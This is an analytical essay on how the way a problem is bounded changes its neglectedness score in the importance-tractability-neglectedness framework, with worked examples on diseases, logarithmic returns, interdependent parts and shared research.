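# How the Boundaries of a Problem Change Judgments of Its Neglectedness

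## The neglectedness score and the quantities it needs

People who want their money or career to do as much good as possible often begin by comparing whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming. They consider, among other things, how neglected each problem is. A problem is neglected when few people and little money already go to it, and they expect an extra dollar to achieve more there than in a crowded field. Neglectedness is one of the three factors in the ITN (importance, tractability and neglectedness) framework, a method for estimating how much good extra resources would do on a problem. The framework is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

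How neglected a piece of work looks can depend on the name someone gives to the problem. According to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, almost two thirds of ill health worldwide results from ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent its physical causes. A laboratory that studies how cells accumulate damage over the decades belongs to a small, neglected field if the problem is called "preventing the causes of ageing", but to a field with a great many laboratories and far more money if it is called "biomedical research". The laboratory's experiments, and what it would discover with another dollar, are the same under either name.

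### Three factors and how they multiply

*Scale*, also called importance, is the good that would come from solving a problem completely. 80,000 Hours measures it in several ways, including years of healthy life and the risk of human extinction. Cancer accounts for 8% of ill health worldwide and malaria for 2.7%, so cancer has about three times the scale when measured by health.

*Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. A problem's *neglectedness* depends on the total resources already going to it, and a smaller total makes it more neglected. That total is the *denominator* because the calculation divides scale by it. The formal measure of neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises the total, which is 1% if the total is $100 and 0.0000001% if it is $1 billion.

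The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the quantitative version in late 2014, as EA Forum's *ITN framework* records, and 80,000 Hours adopted it. It defines the factors so that they multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

"% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

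Suppose, as an invented example, that eliminating a disease would be worth 1 million years of healthy life, that funders spend $20 million a year on it, and that 1% more funding would solve 0.1% of the problem. Solving 1% of the problem would therefore be worth 10,000 healthy years. An extra 1% of funding costs $200,000 and solves 0.1% of the problem, which is worth 1,000 healthy years. Each extra dollar therefore buys 0.005 healthy years, or one healthy year for every $200.

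In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) put the same thing in terms of derivatives. Write V for value, p for the share of the problem solved and R for the resources going to it:

dV/dR = (dV/dp) × (dp ÷ (dR/R)) × (1/R)

He described the factorisation as mathematically trivial, since it takes the quantity on the left and inserts terms that cancel. Any merit it has comes from the pieces being easier to estimate than the whole. The middle term is an elasticity, which compares a proportional increase in work with the proportion of a solution that results. The last term is one over the total work. Cotton-Barratt prefers to call it "uncrowdedness", because people also call an area neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources.

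80,000 Hours turns the multiplication into addition by scoring each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. A problem that receives $10 billion a year scores 2 for neglectedness, and one that receives $100 million scores 6. When two problems' total scores differ by four points or more, a factor of at least a hundred, the organisation is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is more effective to work on. It treats a gap of three or less as a close call. If two people agree on a problem's scale and solvability, but one counts $100 million a year as going to it and the other counts $10 billion, their total scores for it differ by four points. The first person could then be reasonably confident that the problem is more effective to work on than a rival that the second person scores as equal to it.

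### Diminishing and logarithmic returns

The usual reason for counting the money already going to a problem is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a gold field, where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels and later ones need heavy machinery. He also gives the real example of mass vaccination, which he thinks was probably the best buy in global health until the Gates Foundation funded much of it. The best remaining opportunity is now less cost-effective than vaccination was.

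The denominator matters because of diminishing returns. If every million dollars solved the same share of a problem, a 1% increase in a large budget would cost more than a 1% increase in a small one but solve proportionally more, so the two effects would cancel. Because neglectedness depends on diminishing returns, the philosopher William MacAskill and two colleagues later proposed a framework that replaces it with "leverage", a broader term that also covers constant and increasing returns.

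More specifically, users of the ITN framework usually assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of resources yields the same further progress. In the invented case, going from $20 million to $40 million a year would solve about 7% of the disease problem. Going from $40 million to $80 million would solve about another 7%, at twice the cost. The marginal cost of a healthy year rises from $200 to $400 and then to $800.

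(A doubling solves 7% there, although a hundred times the effect of the first 1% increase would be 10%, because each successive dollar does less. 80,000 Hours defines solvability by a doubling and Cotton-Barratt by a small increase, so their numbers differ. Under logarithmic returns they differ by the same factor for every problem, about 0.69, and rankings come out the same.)

Some evidence supports the assumption, mostly for whole fields. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) calls it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as one would expect if every doubling of resources produced the same amount of progress. Drug approvals in the United States show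 a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt grants that other causes may be involved. He also shows how to quantify the effect. If investment in medical research grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by about six months a decade, then each 3% increase in the field's total resources goes with about 0.6 months of healthy life. He expects returns to be higher than logarithmic early in a field's history and lower towards the end.

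Logarithmic returns shorten the formula considerably. Tractability becomes a constant, k, and what remains is:

marginal return = k × scale ÷ resources

The *marginal return* is the good done by the next dollar. The rule requires scale and tractability to stay fixed as spending grows, an assumption that *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* traces to Cotton-Barratt's talk. If two problems are also about equally tractable, k cancels and the comparison depends only on each problem's ratio of scale to resources.

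That ratio can be worked out for cancer and tuberculosis. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving (the large American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy), reports that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives roughly a hundred times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. If deaths measure scale and the two problems are equally tractable, an extra research dollar does 100 ÷ 8, or about 12, times as much good against tuberculosis as against cancer. Coefficient Giving does not give that number, and it is right to be cautious. Equal tractability is a guess, deaths are a crude measure of scale, and both budgets leave out spending on treatment and prevention.

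### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some problems, such as proving a theorem or building a working fusion reactor, yield almost no value until they are solved, and nobody can say beforehand how much solving them will cost. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (July 2014), Cotton-Barratt modelled such a problem as a threshold. Spending achieves nothing until it reaches the threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. The investigator may not know the threshold even to within a factor of ten.

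A *log-uniform prior* is a simple way to represent that ignorance. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and a log-uniform one gives equal probability to each tenfold range of cost between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of $1 million and $1 billion, there is a one in three chance that the solution costs between $1 million and $10 million, and the same chance for $10 million to $100 million and for $100 million to $1 billion.

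Between the limits, expected returns are then logarithmic, and the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is roughly proportional to one over the amount already spent. The relationship is only rough because spending without success makes the remaining possibilities more likely. If the upper limit stays at $1 billion, the next dollar's chance is about 1 in 46 million after $10 million has been spent without success, and about 1 in 230 million after $100 million. Ten times the spending therefore cuts the chance by a factor of five.

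In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014), Cotton-Barratt added the value of a solution to this model. He multiplied it by the chance of success and got a product of scale, tractability and one over resources. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. He tested the model on nuclear fusion, assuming that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's. He estimated $22 of benefit per dollar.

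That estimate is more sensitive to the $5 billion than to the guess about how much more work fusion needs. The guess enters only through a logarithm, so changing "100 times" to "10,000 times" halves the answer, to $11. Cotton-Barratt concluded that errors about difficulty have a limited effect, at least when a problem is plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy. The $5 billion is the denominator, so an error there changes the answer proportionally. If the right figure were $50 billion, the answer would fall tenfold.

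### Where the framework came from

The informal idea came before the formula. Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky developed it at the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a project called GiveWell Labs that later became Open Philanthropy. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) planned to ask of each candidate what the problem was, what might be done about it and who else was working on it. He wanted areas where philanthropic money was unusually scarce relative to their importance and tractability. He did not multiply the answers together, and he acknowledged that they would involve judgment calls. GiveWell later named its criteria importance, tractability and crowdedness, and applied them to broad areas of work rather than narrow interventions.

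80,000 Hours published its quantitative version in 2016. At first it scored solvability qualitatively. In a later revision, it switched to the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes. Coefficient Giving still uses the informal version as a set of proxies for cost-effectiveness.

In his informal version, Karnofsky used the "cause" as his unit. He roughly defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities whose workers are likely to deal with each other, and which an evaluator needs overlapping knowledge to judge. This definition excludes some groupings. Cotton-Barratt's formula replaced causes with problems but did not define a problem.

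### What "the problem" refers to

All three factors depend on what counts as "the problem". Scale is the good of solving the problem, tractability is measured as a share of it, and the denominator is the resources already going to it. The boundary has to be chosen before the formula is applied, and the units cancel whether the problem is "ageing", "biomedical research" or "health".

Even the scale of a problem can be ambiguous when its boundaries are unclear. In *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, a post from January 2016, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asks whether the importance of cash transfers to very poor households should depend on how many people live in extreme poverty or on how poor the recipients are. He answers that it depends on the type of work. The size of the whole problem matters for a new invention that could help solve it, while the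 severity of the problem per recipient matters when providing more of something that already exists.

The denominator raises a similar difficulty. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers working on something else. It usually leaves such indirect effort out of the count and relies on the solvability score to correct for the omission, because doubling a small direct effort will not solve much if others have already tried the promising approaches. This works if whoever scores solvability accounts for the omitted work.

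80,000 Hours advises fixing a problem's scope before scoring it. Someone assessing "global health" should list which diseases and countries the term covers, and use the same definition for scale and neglectedness, because the ratio of the two is what matters. This advice makes the score consistent but leaves the choice of scope open. 80,000 Hours also warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

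## How the score changes when a problem is split into parts

Splitting a problem into parts divides both its scale and its budget, but not necessarily in the same proportions. For example, "infectious disease" in some region might be split into malaria, measles and rabies. Each has a smaller scale than the whole and receives less money, so each could score higher or lower than the whole. Under three conditions, the scores of the parts exactly determine the score of the whole.

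The parts have to be independent, equally tractable and subject to logarithmic returns. Independence means, for example, that progress against malaria does not change the value of progress against rabies. Logarithmic returns are only a default assumption. Cotton-Barratt expects them where an area contains many one-off problems that are not too similar to one another, and according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy tended to think of its own grantmaking that way.

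### The whole as a weighted average

In this invented example, eliminating malaria from the region would be worth 50,000 years of healthy life, eliminating measles 30,000 and eliminating rabies 20,000. Funders spend $80 million a year on malaria, $18 million on measles and $2 million on rabies.

| Problem | Scale (thousand healthy years) | Budget ($ million) | Score (scale ÷ budget) | Share of scale | Share of budget |
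|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 50 | 80 | 0.625 | 50% | 80% |
| Measles | 30 | 18 | 1.67 | 30% | 18% |
| Rabies | 20 | 2 | 10 | 20% | 2% |
| Infectious disease | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If 1% more money solves 0.1% of any of these diseases, an extra healthy year costs $16,000 through work on malaria, $6,000 on measles and $1,000 on rabies. The same calculation for "infectious disease" as a single problem gives $10,000, which is not the figure for any disease in the table.

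The score of the whole is the average of the parts' scores, with each part weighted by its share of current spending:

0.80 × 0.625 + 0.18 × 1.67 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1

The score of the whole problem is always the average of its parts' scores, weighted by budget. A part's score is its scale divided by its budget, and its weight is its budget divided by the total budget. Multiplying the two cancels the part's budget and leaves its scale divided by the total budget. Adding these up over all the parts gives the total scale divided by the total budget, which is the score of the whole.

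The score of the whole is an average of its parts' scores, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Splitting the problem makes no difference only when every part has the same score, which happens when funders spend on each part in proportion to its scale. In the example, they would have to spend $50 million on malaria, $30 million on measles and $20 million on rabies. All four rows would then have a score of 1, so it would not matter which one a donor looked at.

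A part scores higher than the whole exactly when its share of the scale is larger than its share of the budget, and the ratio of the two shares is its score relative to the whole. Rabies has 20% of the scale and 2% of the budget, so it scores ten times as high as infectious disease. Malaria has 50% of the scale and 80% of the budget, so it scores 0.625 times as high. In 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scoring system, rabies gains 3.4 points because its budget is 50 times smaller and loses 1.4 points because it has a fifth of the scale. The net gain is two points, which the organisation would still treat as a close call.

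The test can show how uneven the funding within a large field would have to be for one of its parts to outscore a rival field. By Coefficient Giving's figures, tuberculosis research scores about 12.5 times as high as cancer research. A cancer that causes 5% of all cancer deaths would match tuberculosis if it received 0.4% of the cancer budget, or about $320 million a year. If it received less, it would be the better target, even though cancer research as a whole scores much lower. This assumes equal tractability and requires knowing how much of the cancer budget goes to that cancer, which is hard to establish because so much research bears on several cancers at once.

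Equal tractability is the easiest of the three conditions to relax. If tractability differs between parts, multiplying each part's scale by its tractability makes the averaging work as before. Suppose rabies is ten times harder to make progress on than the other two diseases. Its score falls from 10 to 1, and the score of the whole falls to 0.82. Rabies still scores slightly higher than infectious disease as a whole, but it now scores lower than measles. A small budget is some evidence of such difficulty, since funders may have stayed away because they saw nothing useful to pay for. So a part that looks ten times better than the whole on scale and budget alone probably isn't ten times better.

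### Splitting again

The parts can be divided further, and this can change the ranking. Suppose that measles in remote villages accounts for 12,000 of the 30,000 healthy years but receives only $1 million of the $18 million. Village measles then scores 12 and town measles about 1.06. Village measles now scores higher than rabies, although measles as a whole scored one-sixth as high as rabies. Rabies might have a part that scores even higher, but nobody would see it without dividing rabies too.

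Whenever a problem is split, at least one part scores as high as the whole, and usually higher. So the highest score on a list tends to rise as the list gets finer, even if what funders do and how well it works stay the same. This favours finely divided fields in comparisons with undivided ones. If road injuries as a whole score 2, they rank above infectious disease as a whole but below rabies, which is only one part of it. The sensible next step is to look at the parts of road injuries, one of which may well score 15.

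Splitting a problem into parts is legitimate as long as each part's scale is reduced along with its budget. 80,000 Hours asks how many people or dollars are going towards a problem, and *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes asking the same about a particular solution. The averaging result supports this proposal, because a crowded problem can contain a neglected solution, just as infectious disease contains rabies. But a solution's scale is only what that solution could achieve. If a solution could remove at most 5% of the problem and receives 1% of the money, it scores five times as high as the whole problem. Dividing the whole problem's scale by the solution's budget would make the score a hundred times as high, which is the error of mismatched boundaries.

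### Where the extra money goes

Infectious disease scores 1, while malaria scores 0.625, measles 1.67 and rabies 10. All four scores are correct, but they describe different ways of spending a dollar. Each disease's score applies to a dollar spent only on that disease. The score for infectious disease applies to a dollar split in the same proportions as existing funding, with 80 cents for malaria, 18 cents for measles and 2 cents for rabies.

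A donor who divides a dollar among the three diseases in proportion to their scale gets an average score of 2.8. Dividing it equally gives 4.1, because rabies then receives a third of the money, compared with a fiftieth of current spending. Putting everything into rabies gives 10, and putting it all into malaria gives 0.625. So the broad score can be too low or too high for a particular donor, depending on where the money goes.

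Funding agencies do not necessarily follow the proportional rule either. *Resource Allocation across Fields* (Ottaviani 2019) describes the two most common ways of splitting a research budget. The US National Science Foundation ($7.8 billion in 2018) sets a budget for each field in advance, while the European Research Council (€13.1 billion for 2014 to 2020) divides its money in proportion to the applications from each field. An extra dollar for the American agency would match the broad score only if the agency raised every field's budget by the same percentage. The European agency would divide extra money according to applications, which may not be spread across fields in the same way as existing spending.

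The narrow score is the relevant one for most individuals, because someone who takes a job on rabies puts all of their working hours into rabies. The broad score would suit a donor to a general fund that supports the whole field roughly in its current proportions, or someone who has chosen to work on infectious disease but knows only that they will probably end up where most of the jobs are.

#### Existing shares or the best allocation?

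Some users of the framework state a different condition. They argue that a broad problem without cross-cutting work is just a set of separate problems, and that the framework's assumptions hold for the set only if each extra unit of resources goes to the best available part. If extra units went to parts at random, overall progress would look a fair bit worse, even if progress on each part followed a logarithmic curve.

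This is consistent with the averaging result because it concerns how much a field has achieved at a given budget. The averaging result concerns how much the next dollar adds when extra money follows existing shares, however bad they are.

Under logarithmic returns, the progress in each part is k × its scale × ln(its budget), plus a constant, where k is the tractability and ln is the natural logarithm. If a part always receives the same share of the total, then ln(its budget) is ln(total budget) plus a constant. Adding up the parts gives

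total progress = k × total scale × ln(total budget) + a constant that depends on the shares

The shares affect only the constant. Two fields with equal scales and budgets, one of which divides its money well and the other badly, therefore have curves of the same shape and the same slope, and the badly divided one sits lower. In the example, $100 million divided 80/18/2 achieves about as much as $68 million divided in the best way, which is 50/30/20. The misallocation wastes almost a third of the budget, yet the broad score is 1 in both cases. (An equal three-way split would waste only about 7%, so under these assumptions spreading money at random over a few parts of similar size is not such a disaster.)

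When spending is already proportional to scale, both conditions hold, because the best way to divide an extra dollar is the way funders divide the existing ones. The conditions do not both hold if existing spending is out of proportion to scale. In that case, a donor who allocates the next dollar optimally gets 10, so the broad score of 1 is far too low.

The optimal-allocation condition may appeal partly because of the theory behind logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt derives these returns for a whole area from the idea that people take its cheapest and best opportunities first, so a field whose members ignored good opportunities for decades need not have them. But that idea is an assumption about how progress happens within a field, while the averaging result assumes only that each part already has logarithmic returns.

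A neglected part also loses its advantage as it receives more money, which matters to large funders. Suppose a funder has an extra $60 million a year for the region. The best plan is to spend on rabies alone until its score falls to that of measles, which takes $10 million. The funder then spends on measles and rabies in the ratio three to two until both scores fall to malaria's 0.625. That takes the other $50 million and leaves annual spending at $80 million for malaria, $48 million for measles and $32 million for rabies. Any further money is best split among all three in proportion to their scale.

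With the tractability assumed above, the $60 million buys about 8,500 healthy years. If the funder had increased every budget by 60% instead, it would have bought about 4,700. The best plan therefore does 1.8 times as well, a substantial gain but much smaller than the initial tenfold difference in score between rabies and the whole. This is because the scores measure the value of the next dollar, and a large enough funder changes them as it spends.

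### Parts that depend on one another

So far, the value of a healthy year gained from measles has not depended on what happens with rabies. In many problems, however, the value of progress on one part depends on what happens with another. Suppose the region can end measles only if researchers develop a vaccine that survives heat and health workers build a network of clinics to deliver it. If the vaccine has a 90% chance of success and the network has an independent 10% chance, the region has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of ending measles.

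Raising the network's chance of working from 10% to 11% lifts the overall chance from 9% to 9.9%. Raising the vaccine's chance from 90% to 91% lifts it only to 9.1%. An extra percentage point on the weaker part raises the overall chance nine times as much, because improving one part helps only when the other works, and the vaccine is nine times as likely to work as the network.

The reverse is true if either part is enough. Suppose instead that the region needs only one of two rival vaccines, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. The overall chance of success is 91%. Adding a percentage point to the weaker vaccine's chance raises the total to 91.1%, while adding one to the stronger vaccine's chance raises it to 91.9%. The weaker vaccine's point adds one ninth as much because it matters only in the 10% of cases where the stronger vaccine fails.

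Engineers call this quantity the Birnbaum importance of a component. It is the rate at which the system's reliability rises with the component's reliability, and it equals the probability that the component is decisive, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if it fails. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) calculates it for three components with reliabilities of 95%, 99% and 96%. If the system needs all three (components in series), it works about 90% of the time, and the importances are 0.950, 0.912 and 0.941 respectively. The least reliable component matters most, though not by much. If any one component is enough (components in parallel), the importances are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.0005, and the most reliable component matters most. All three numbers are small because the system already works 99.998% of the time.

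A part's scale is the value of the whole solution multiplied by the chance that the part is decisive. That chance depends entirely on the other parts, and therefore on how much people spend on them. If more funding raises the clinic network's chance of success from 10% to 50%, each point of progress on the heat-stable vaccine becomes worth five times as much. The vaccine's neglectedness stays the same because its budget hasn't changed. With rival vaccines the effect is reversed, so raising the weaker one's chance from 10% to 50% cuts the value of a point on the stronger one from 0.9 to 0.5.

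For the same reason, the scales of the parts need not add up to the scale of the whole. Take the value of ending measles as 100. When the region needs both the vaccine and the network, it starts with a 9% chance of success, worth 9, so making both certain is worth 91. Making only the network certain raises the chance from 9% to 90%, which is worth 81. Making only the vaccine certain is worth 1. These add up to 82, and the remaining 9 is gained only when both are made certain. With rival vaccines, the whole remaining problem is worth 9. Making either vaccine certain solves all of it, so each part has a scale of 9 and the sum is 18.

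Work on AI safety could contain both patterns. Two research agendas that pursue the same result by different methods are alternatives, so success in one lowers the scale of the other. If a good outcome requires researchers to find a safe training method and companies to adopt it, work on adoption is worth more the better the research is going.

#### What survives of the average

The averaging result partly holds even when the parts are not independent. A dollar spread over the parts in proportion to their existing funding returns the weighted average of what a dollar would return in each part. But the broad score may no longer measure that return, because the whole can be much more or less tractable than its parts.

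Suppose a problem has three parts, each with a 10% chance of success, and 1% more money for any part raises its chance to 10.1%. If the solution requires all three, the overall chance is 0.1%, and 1% more money for each part raises it to 0.103%. If any one part is enough, the overall chance is 27.1%, and the same money raises it to about 27.3%. The gain is roughly 80 times larger in the second case, even though the parts have the same budgets and tractability. Someone who assigned the whole problem the tractability of a typical part would rate it too high in the first case and too low in the second.

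When a solution needs several parts to succeed and each is unlikely to, scoring them one at a time can make them all look hopeless. If there are two independent parts, each with a 10% chance of success, raising one to 50% lifts the overall chance from 1% to 5%, a gain of four points. Raising both lifts it to 25%, a gain of 24 points. A funder who considers the parts separately sees two projects worth four points each. This is an argument for drawing the boundary broadly, at least for a funder large enough to pay for both parts.

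#### Surviving several risks at once

Catastrophes that could end humanity have the same structure, because humanity has to survive all of them. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between such risks when the chance of surviving each one rises in proportion to the money spent on it. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, the overall chance of survival is 1.6%. Raising the first chance to 9% increases the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% increases it only to 3.2%.

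Their rule gives each risk a "complacency" ratio, the current chance of surviving it divided by the increase in that chance that a given amount of money would buy. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio, until spending has raised that ratio to the level of the next lowest, and then to both together. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving one risk, which the full budget would raise by 40 percentage points, and a 36% chance of surviving a second, which the full budget would raise by 30 points. The ratios are 0.75 and 1.2. The best plan puts 72.5% of the budget into the first risk and the rest into the second, raising the chance of surviving both from 10.8% to 26.1%. If the chance of surviving the second risk were 60% instead of 36%, with everything else the same, its ratio would be 2 and the best plan would put the entire budget into the first risk, even though nothing about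 the first risk had changed.

This matters more in practice when the risks are large. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that its illustrative task had a starting survival chance of under 0.1%, and that for risks of 10% or less the gains from reducing separate risks nearly add up. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small gain on the more dangerous risk is worth 10% more than the same gain on the other, and with 80% and 99% it is worth about 24% more. The inputs to an ITN score are usually uncertain by a factor of several, so a 10% correction is negligible. The way the value of progress on one part depends on the others matters much more for an unfinished solution, whose parts often have chances of success of 10% or 30%.

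Elga and colleagues also tested whether people allow for the dependence. They asked Americans recruited online to divide a hypothetical $100 million between three risks, given each risk's probability and how much the whole budget would reduce it. Across two experiments, the 2,072 people who passed a check question spent more on risks that responded better to money, as they should have. But they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, and they generally spread the money too evenly. Their allocations had an average entropy, a measure of evenness, of 1.03. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and an equal three-way split would score 1.10.

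(Some of that evenness may be an artefact. The comparison runs over the 120 tasks, which suggests that it uses the average answer to each task, and when people disagree, the entropy of their average answer is higher than the average entropy of their separate answers. The weak response to survival chances does not have this problem, because the researchers also found it when they fitted a model to individual answers.)

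Rewording the task in terms of survival did not help. Giving participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance did not help either, even though finding that factor is most of the calculation. In that version, 59% of participants failed the check question. The participants were laypeople, and the tasks used constant returns, which the researchers call unrealistic. Their advice is still relevant to anyone who scores parts separately. They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of options with a figure beside each one.

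### Work that serves several parts

Finally, a single dollar can belong to more than one part. Suppose the region instead spends $90 million of its $100 million on research into a cheap diagnostic device that would work for all three diseases, and the rest on work specific to one disease, with $5 million for malaria, $3 million for measles and $2 million for rabies. The scales are still 50, 30 and 20, and infectious disease as a whole still scores 1. The score for rabies depends on how the $90 million is counted.

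| Treatment of the $90 million | Malaria | Measles | Rabies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it towards each disease | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Divide it in proportion to scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it out | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The score for rabies differs by a factor of 46 between the top and bottom rows. In the top row, every disease scores lower than the problem as a whole, which the averaging result seemed to rule out. This happens because spending is double counted, so the three denominators add up to $280 million although funders have spent only $100 million.

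The right row depends on the kind of work. The malaria programme can use a design for a diagnostic device without leaving less for rabies, so the full $90 million has gone towards each disease. If that money does the same job as disease-specific money, then rabies has already had $92 million spent on it, and the next dollar of rabies-only work does as little as the score of 0.22 implies. But an hour a nurse spends on malaria can't also be spent on rabies. It is therefore correct to divide a budget made up mostly of nurses' hours between the diseases, though dividing it by hours worked would be better than dividing it by scale.

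Leaving out the shared work is right only if it does nothing for the disease in question. 80,000 Hours usually corrects for this by lowering the solvability score, but for rabies that would mean reducing tractability by a factor of 46. Few people who estimate solvability by judgment are likely to lower it that much.

Double counting doesn't distort the individual scores in the top row, but the three diseases no longer make up the whole problem. The missing part is the shared research. A dollar spent on the device raises the resources going to all three diseases, so its score is the sum of theirs: 0.53 + 0.32 + 0.22, or about 1.07. If the shared research counts as a fourth part with a budget of $90 million, alongside the diseases' budgets of $5 million, $3 million and $2 million, the budget-weighted average of the four scores is again exactly 1. The highest score is slightly above that of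 the whole problem.

A broad view sometimes reveals an opportunity that none of the narrow ones does. Someone who studied rabies alone would find that a dollar for the device scores 0.22, the same as any other rabies work, and would have no reason to prefer it. Only someone who looks at all three diseases can see that it is worth nearly five times that. In this case, considering the broader problem helps even if the money within each part is already divided perfectly.

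However, the extra value comes only from the shared work, not from everything under the broad name. In the example, a dollar given to "infectious disease" still scores 0.22 if it ends up in a rabies-only project. It therefore makes sense to score the cross-cutting work as a separate problem, with its own budget and a scale that adds up its benefits for each disease. Research on ageing may be an example. If a laboratory found a way to slow the cell damage that contributes to cancer, heart disease and dementia, its value would be the sum of its effects on all three, and people who fund only one of those diseases would see only part of it. The strength of this case for ageing research depends on how much of the damage the diseases have in common.

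## Whether logarithmic returns can hold for a problem and for its parts

If every part of a problem has logarithmic returns, so does the whole, provided that the parts are independent and their shares of the budget stay fixed. But a field can have logarithmic returns while some of its parts do not. Whether a given part has them depends on why the field does. Cotton-Barratt gives two separate arguments for logarithmic returns, one about a single problem of unknown difficulty and the other about an area with many disparate problems, such as a research field or a campaign for a range of related policies.

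### An area with many problems

In the area argument, Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a benefit and a difficulty, the amount of work it takes to solve. He assumes that the difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several factors of ten, so that about as many problems cost $1 million to $10 million as cost $10 million to $100 million. He also assumes that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average than easy ones, and that the benefits aren't too heavy-tailed, meaning that no single discovery is much more valuable than the next best. If one were, progress would jump when somebody made it, and he suggests treating such a case as a single problem instead.

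Logarithmic returns follow almost directly. Solving all the problems in one tenfold range of difficulty costs about ten times as much as solving all those in the range below, and the total benefit is about the same. So each tenfold increase in the field's total spending does roughly as much good as the one before, and the same is true of each doubling.

The argument also depends on people tackling the problems in some sensible order. If they know every benefit and difficulty, they can start with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know only the difficulties, they can start with the easiest problem. If they know nothing, they can work on all the problems at once with equal resources, which Cotton-Barratt calls naive selection. He expects real fields to fall between full knowledge and none, and he finds roughly logarithmic returns in all three cases. He conjectures that people who know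 the benefits but not the difficulties should work on everything at once, with resources in proportion to benefits. If funders did that, splitting the field would not change anybody's score.

Naive selection departs furthest from logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to measure by how much. He took 100 problems of equal benefit, the first with a difficulty of 1 and each 1.05 times harder than the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. (He gives their total difficulty as 2,484, which omits the last problem. The total for all 100 is 2,610.) Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return after spending 1,000 should be a fifth of the return after spending 200, but with naive selection it is about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 it should halve, but it falls only by a factor of about 1.4.

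The gap arises because the field runs out of problems. Under naive selection, the marginal return is inversely proportional to the money already spent on unsolved problems. After 1,000 has been spent, 58 problems are solved, and about 680 of the money has gone to the 42 that remain. After 2,000, 81 are solved, and only about 980 has gone to unsolved problems. With 200 problems instead of 100, spread over more than four factors of ten, the marginal return between 1,000 and 2,000 falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the 2 that the rule requires. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the distortion matters much in practice, since more work on a field usually raises the number of open questions, but he allows that there may be exceptions, such as the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics.

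If people start with the easiest problem, the same 100 problems fit the rule much better. The marginal return falls by a factor of 4.6 between 200 and 1,000, and by a factor of 1.98 between 1,000 and 2,000.

### Which sub-areas keep the rule

Suppose someone takes every second problem in this field, leaving 50 problems with difficulties from 1 to 119. If people solve the easiest first, the marginal return on this half falls by a factor of 1.98 when spending on it goes from 500 to 1,000, so the half behaves like the whole at half the budget. Returns would fall a bit more unevenly in a random half, and so unevenly in a random handful that the rule could hold only as an expectation, before anyone knew which problems were in it. The most valuable problems in a field should also follow the rule, as long as value and difficulty are uncorrelated, because they would then cover the same range of difficulty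 as the rest.

Returns within a narrow band of difficulty are not logarithmic, even when returns to the whole problem are. Among the 15 problems with difficulties between about 50 and 98, spending 274 solves the easiest five, 546 solves nine, and 1,069 solves all fifteen. The first doubling adds four problems and the second adds six, though under logarithmic returns they would add the same number. Returns in the band are nearly constant because its hardest problem costs only about twice as much as its easiest.

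This distorts the neglectedness score too. The 80 easier problems outside the band cost 971 to solve. The band fits the rule almost exactly if an evaluator adds that money to its budget, but an evaluator who scores the band as a separate problem would leave it out. Suppose the field has solved the 80 easier problems and the first one in the band, spending 1,021 in all and 50 inside the band. The next problem costs 52 under either boundary. But if the evaluator uses the field's tractability for the band, the formula gives the band a marginal return about three times as high as the field's, because scale divided by spending is 15 ÷ 50 for the band and 100 ÷ 1,021 for the field. The band's score is wrong even though the evaluator reduced the scale along with the budget, as matched boundaries require. Boundaries such as "the hard part of the problem" or "the questions still open in a mature field"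 select by difficulty in the same way.

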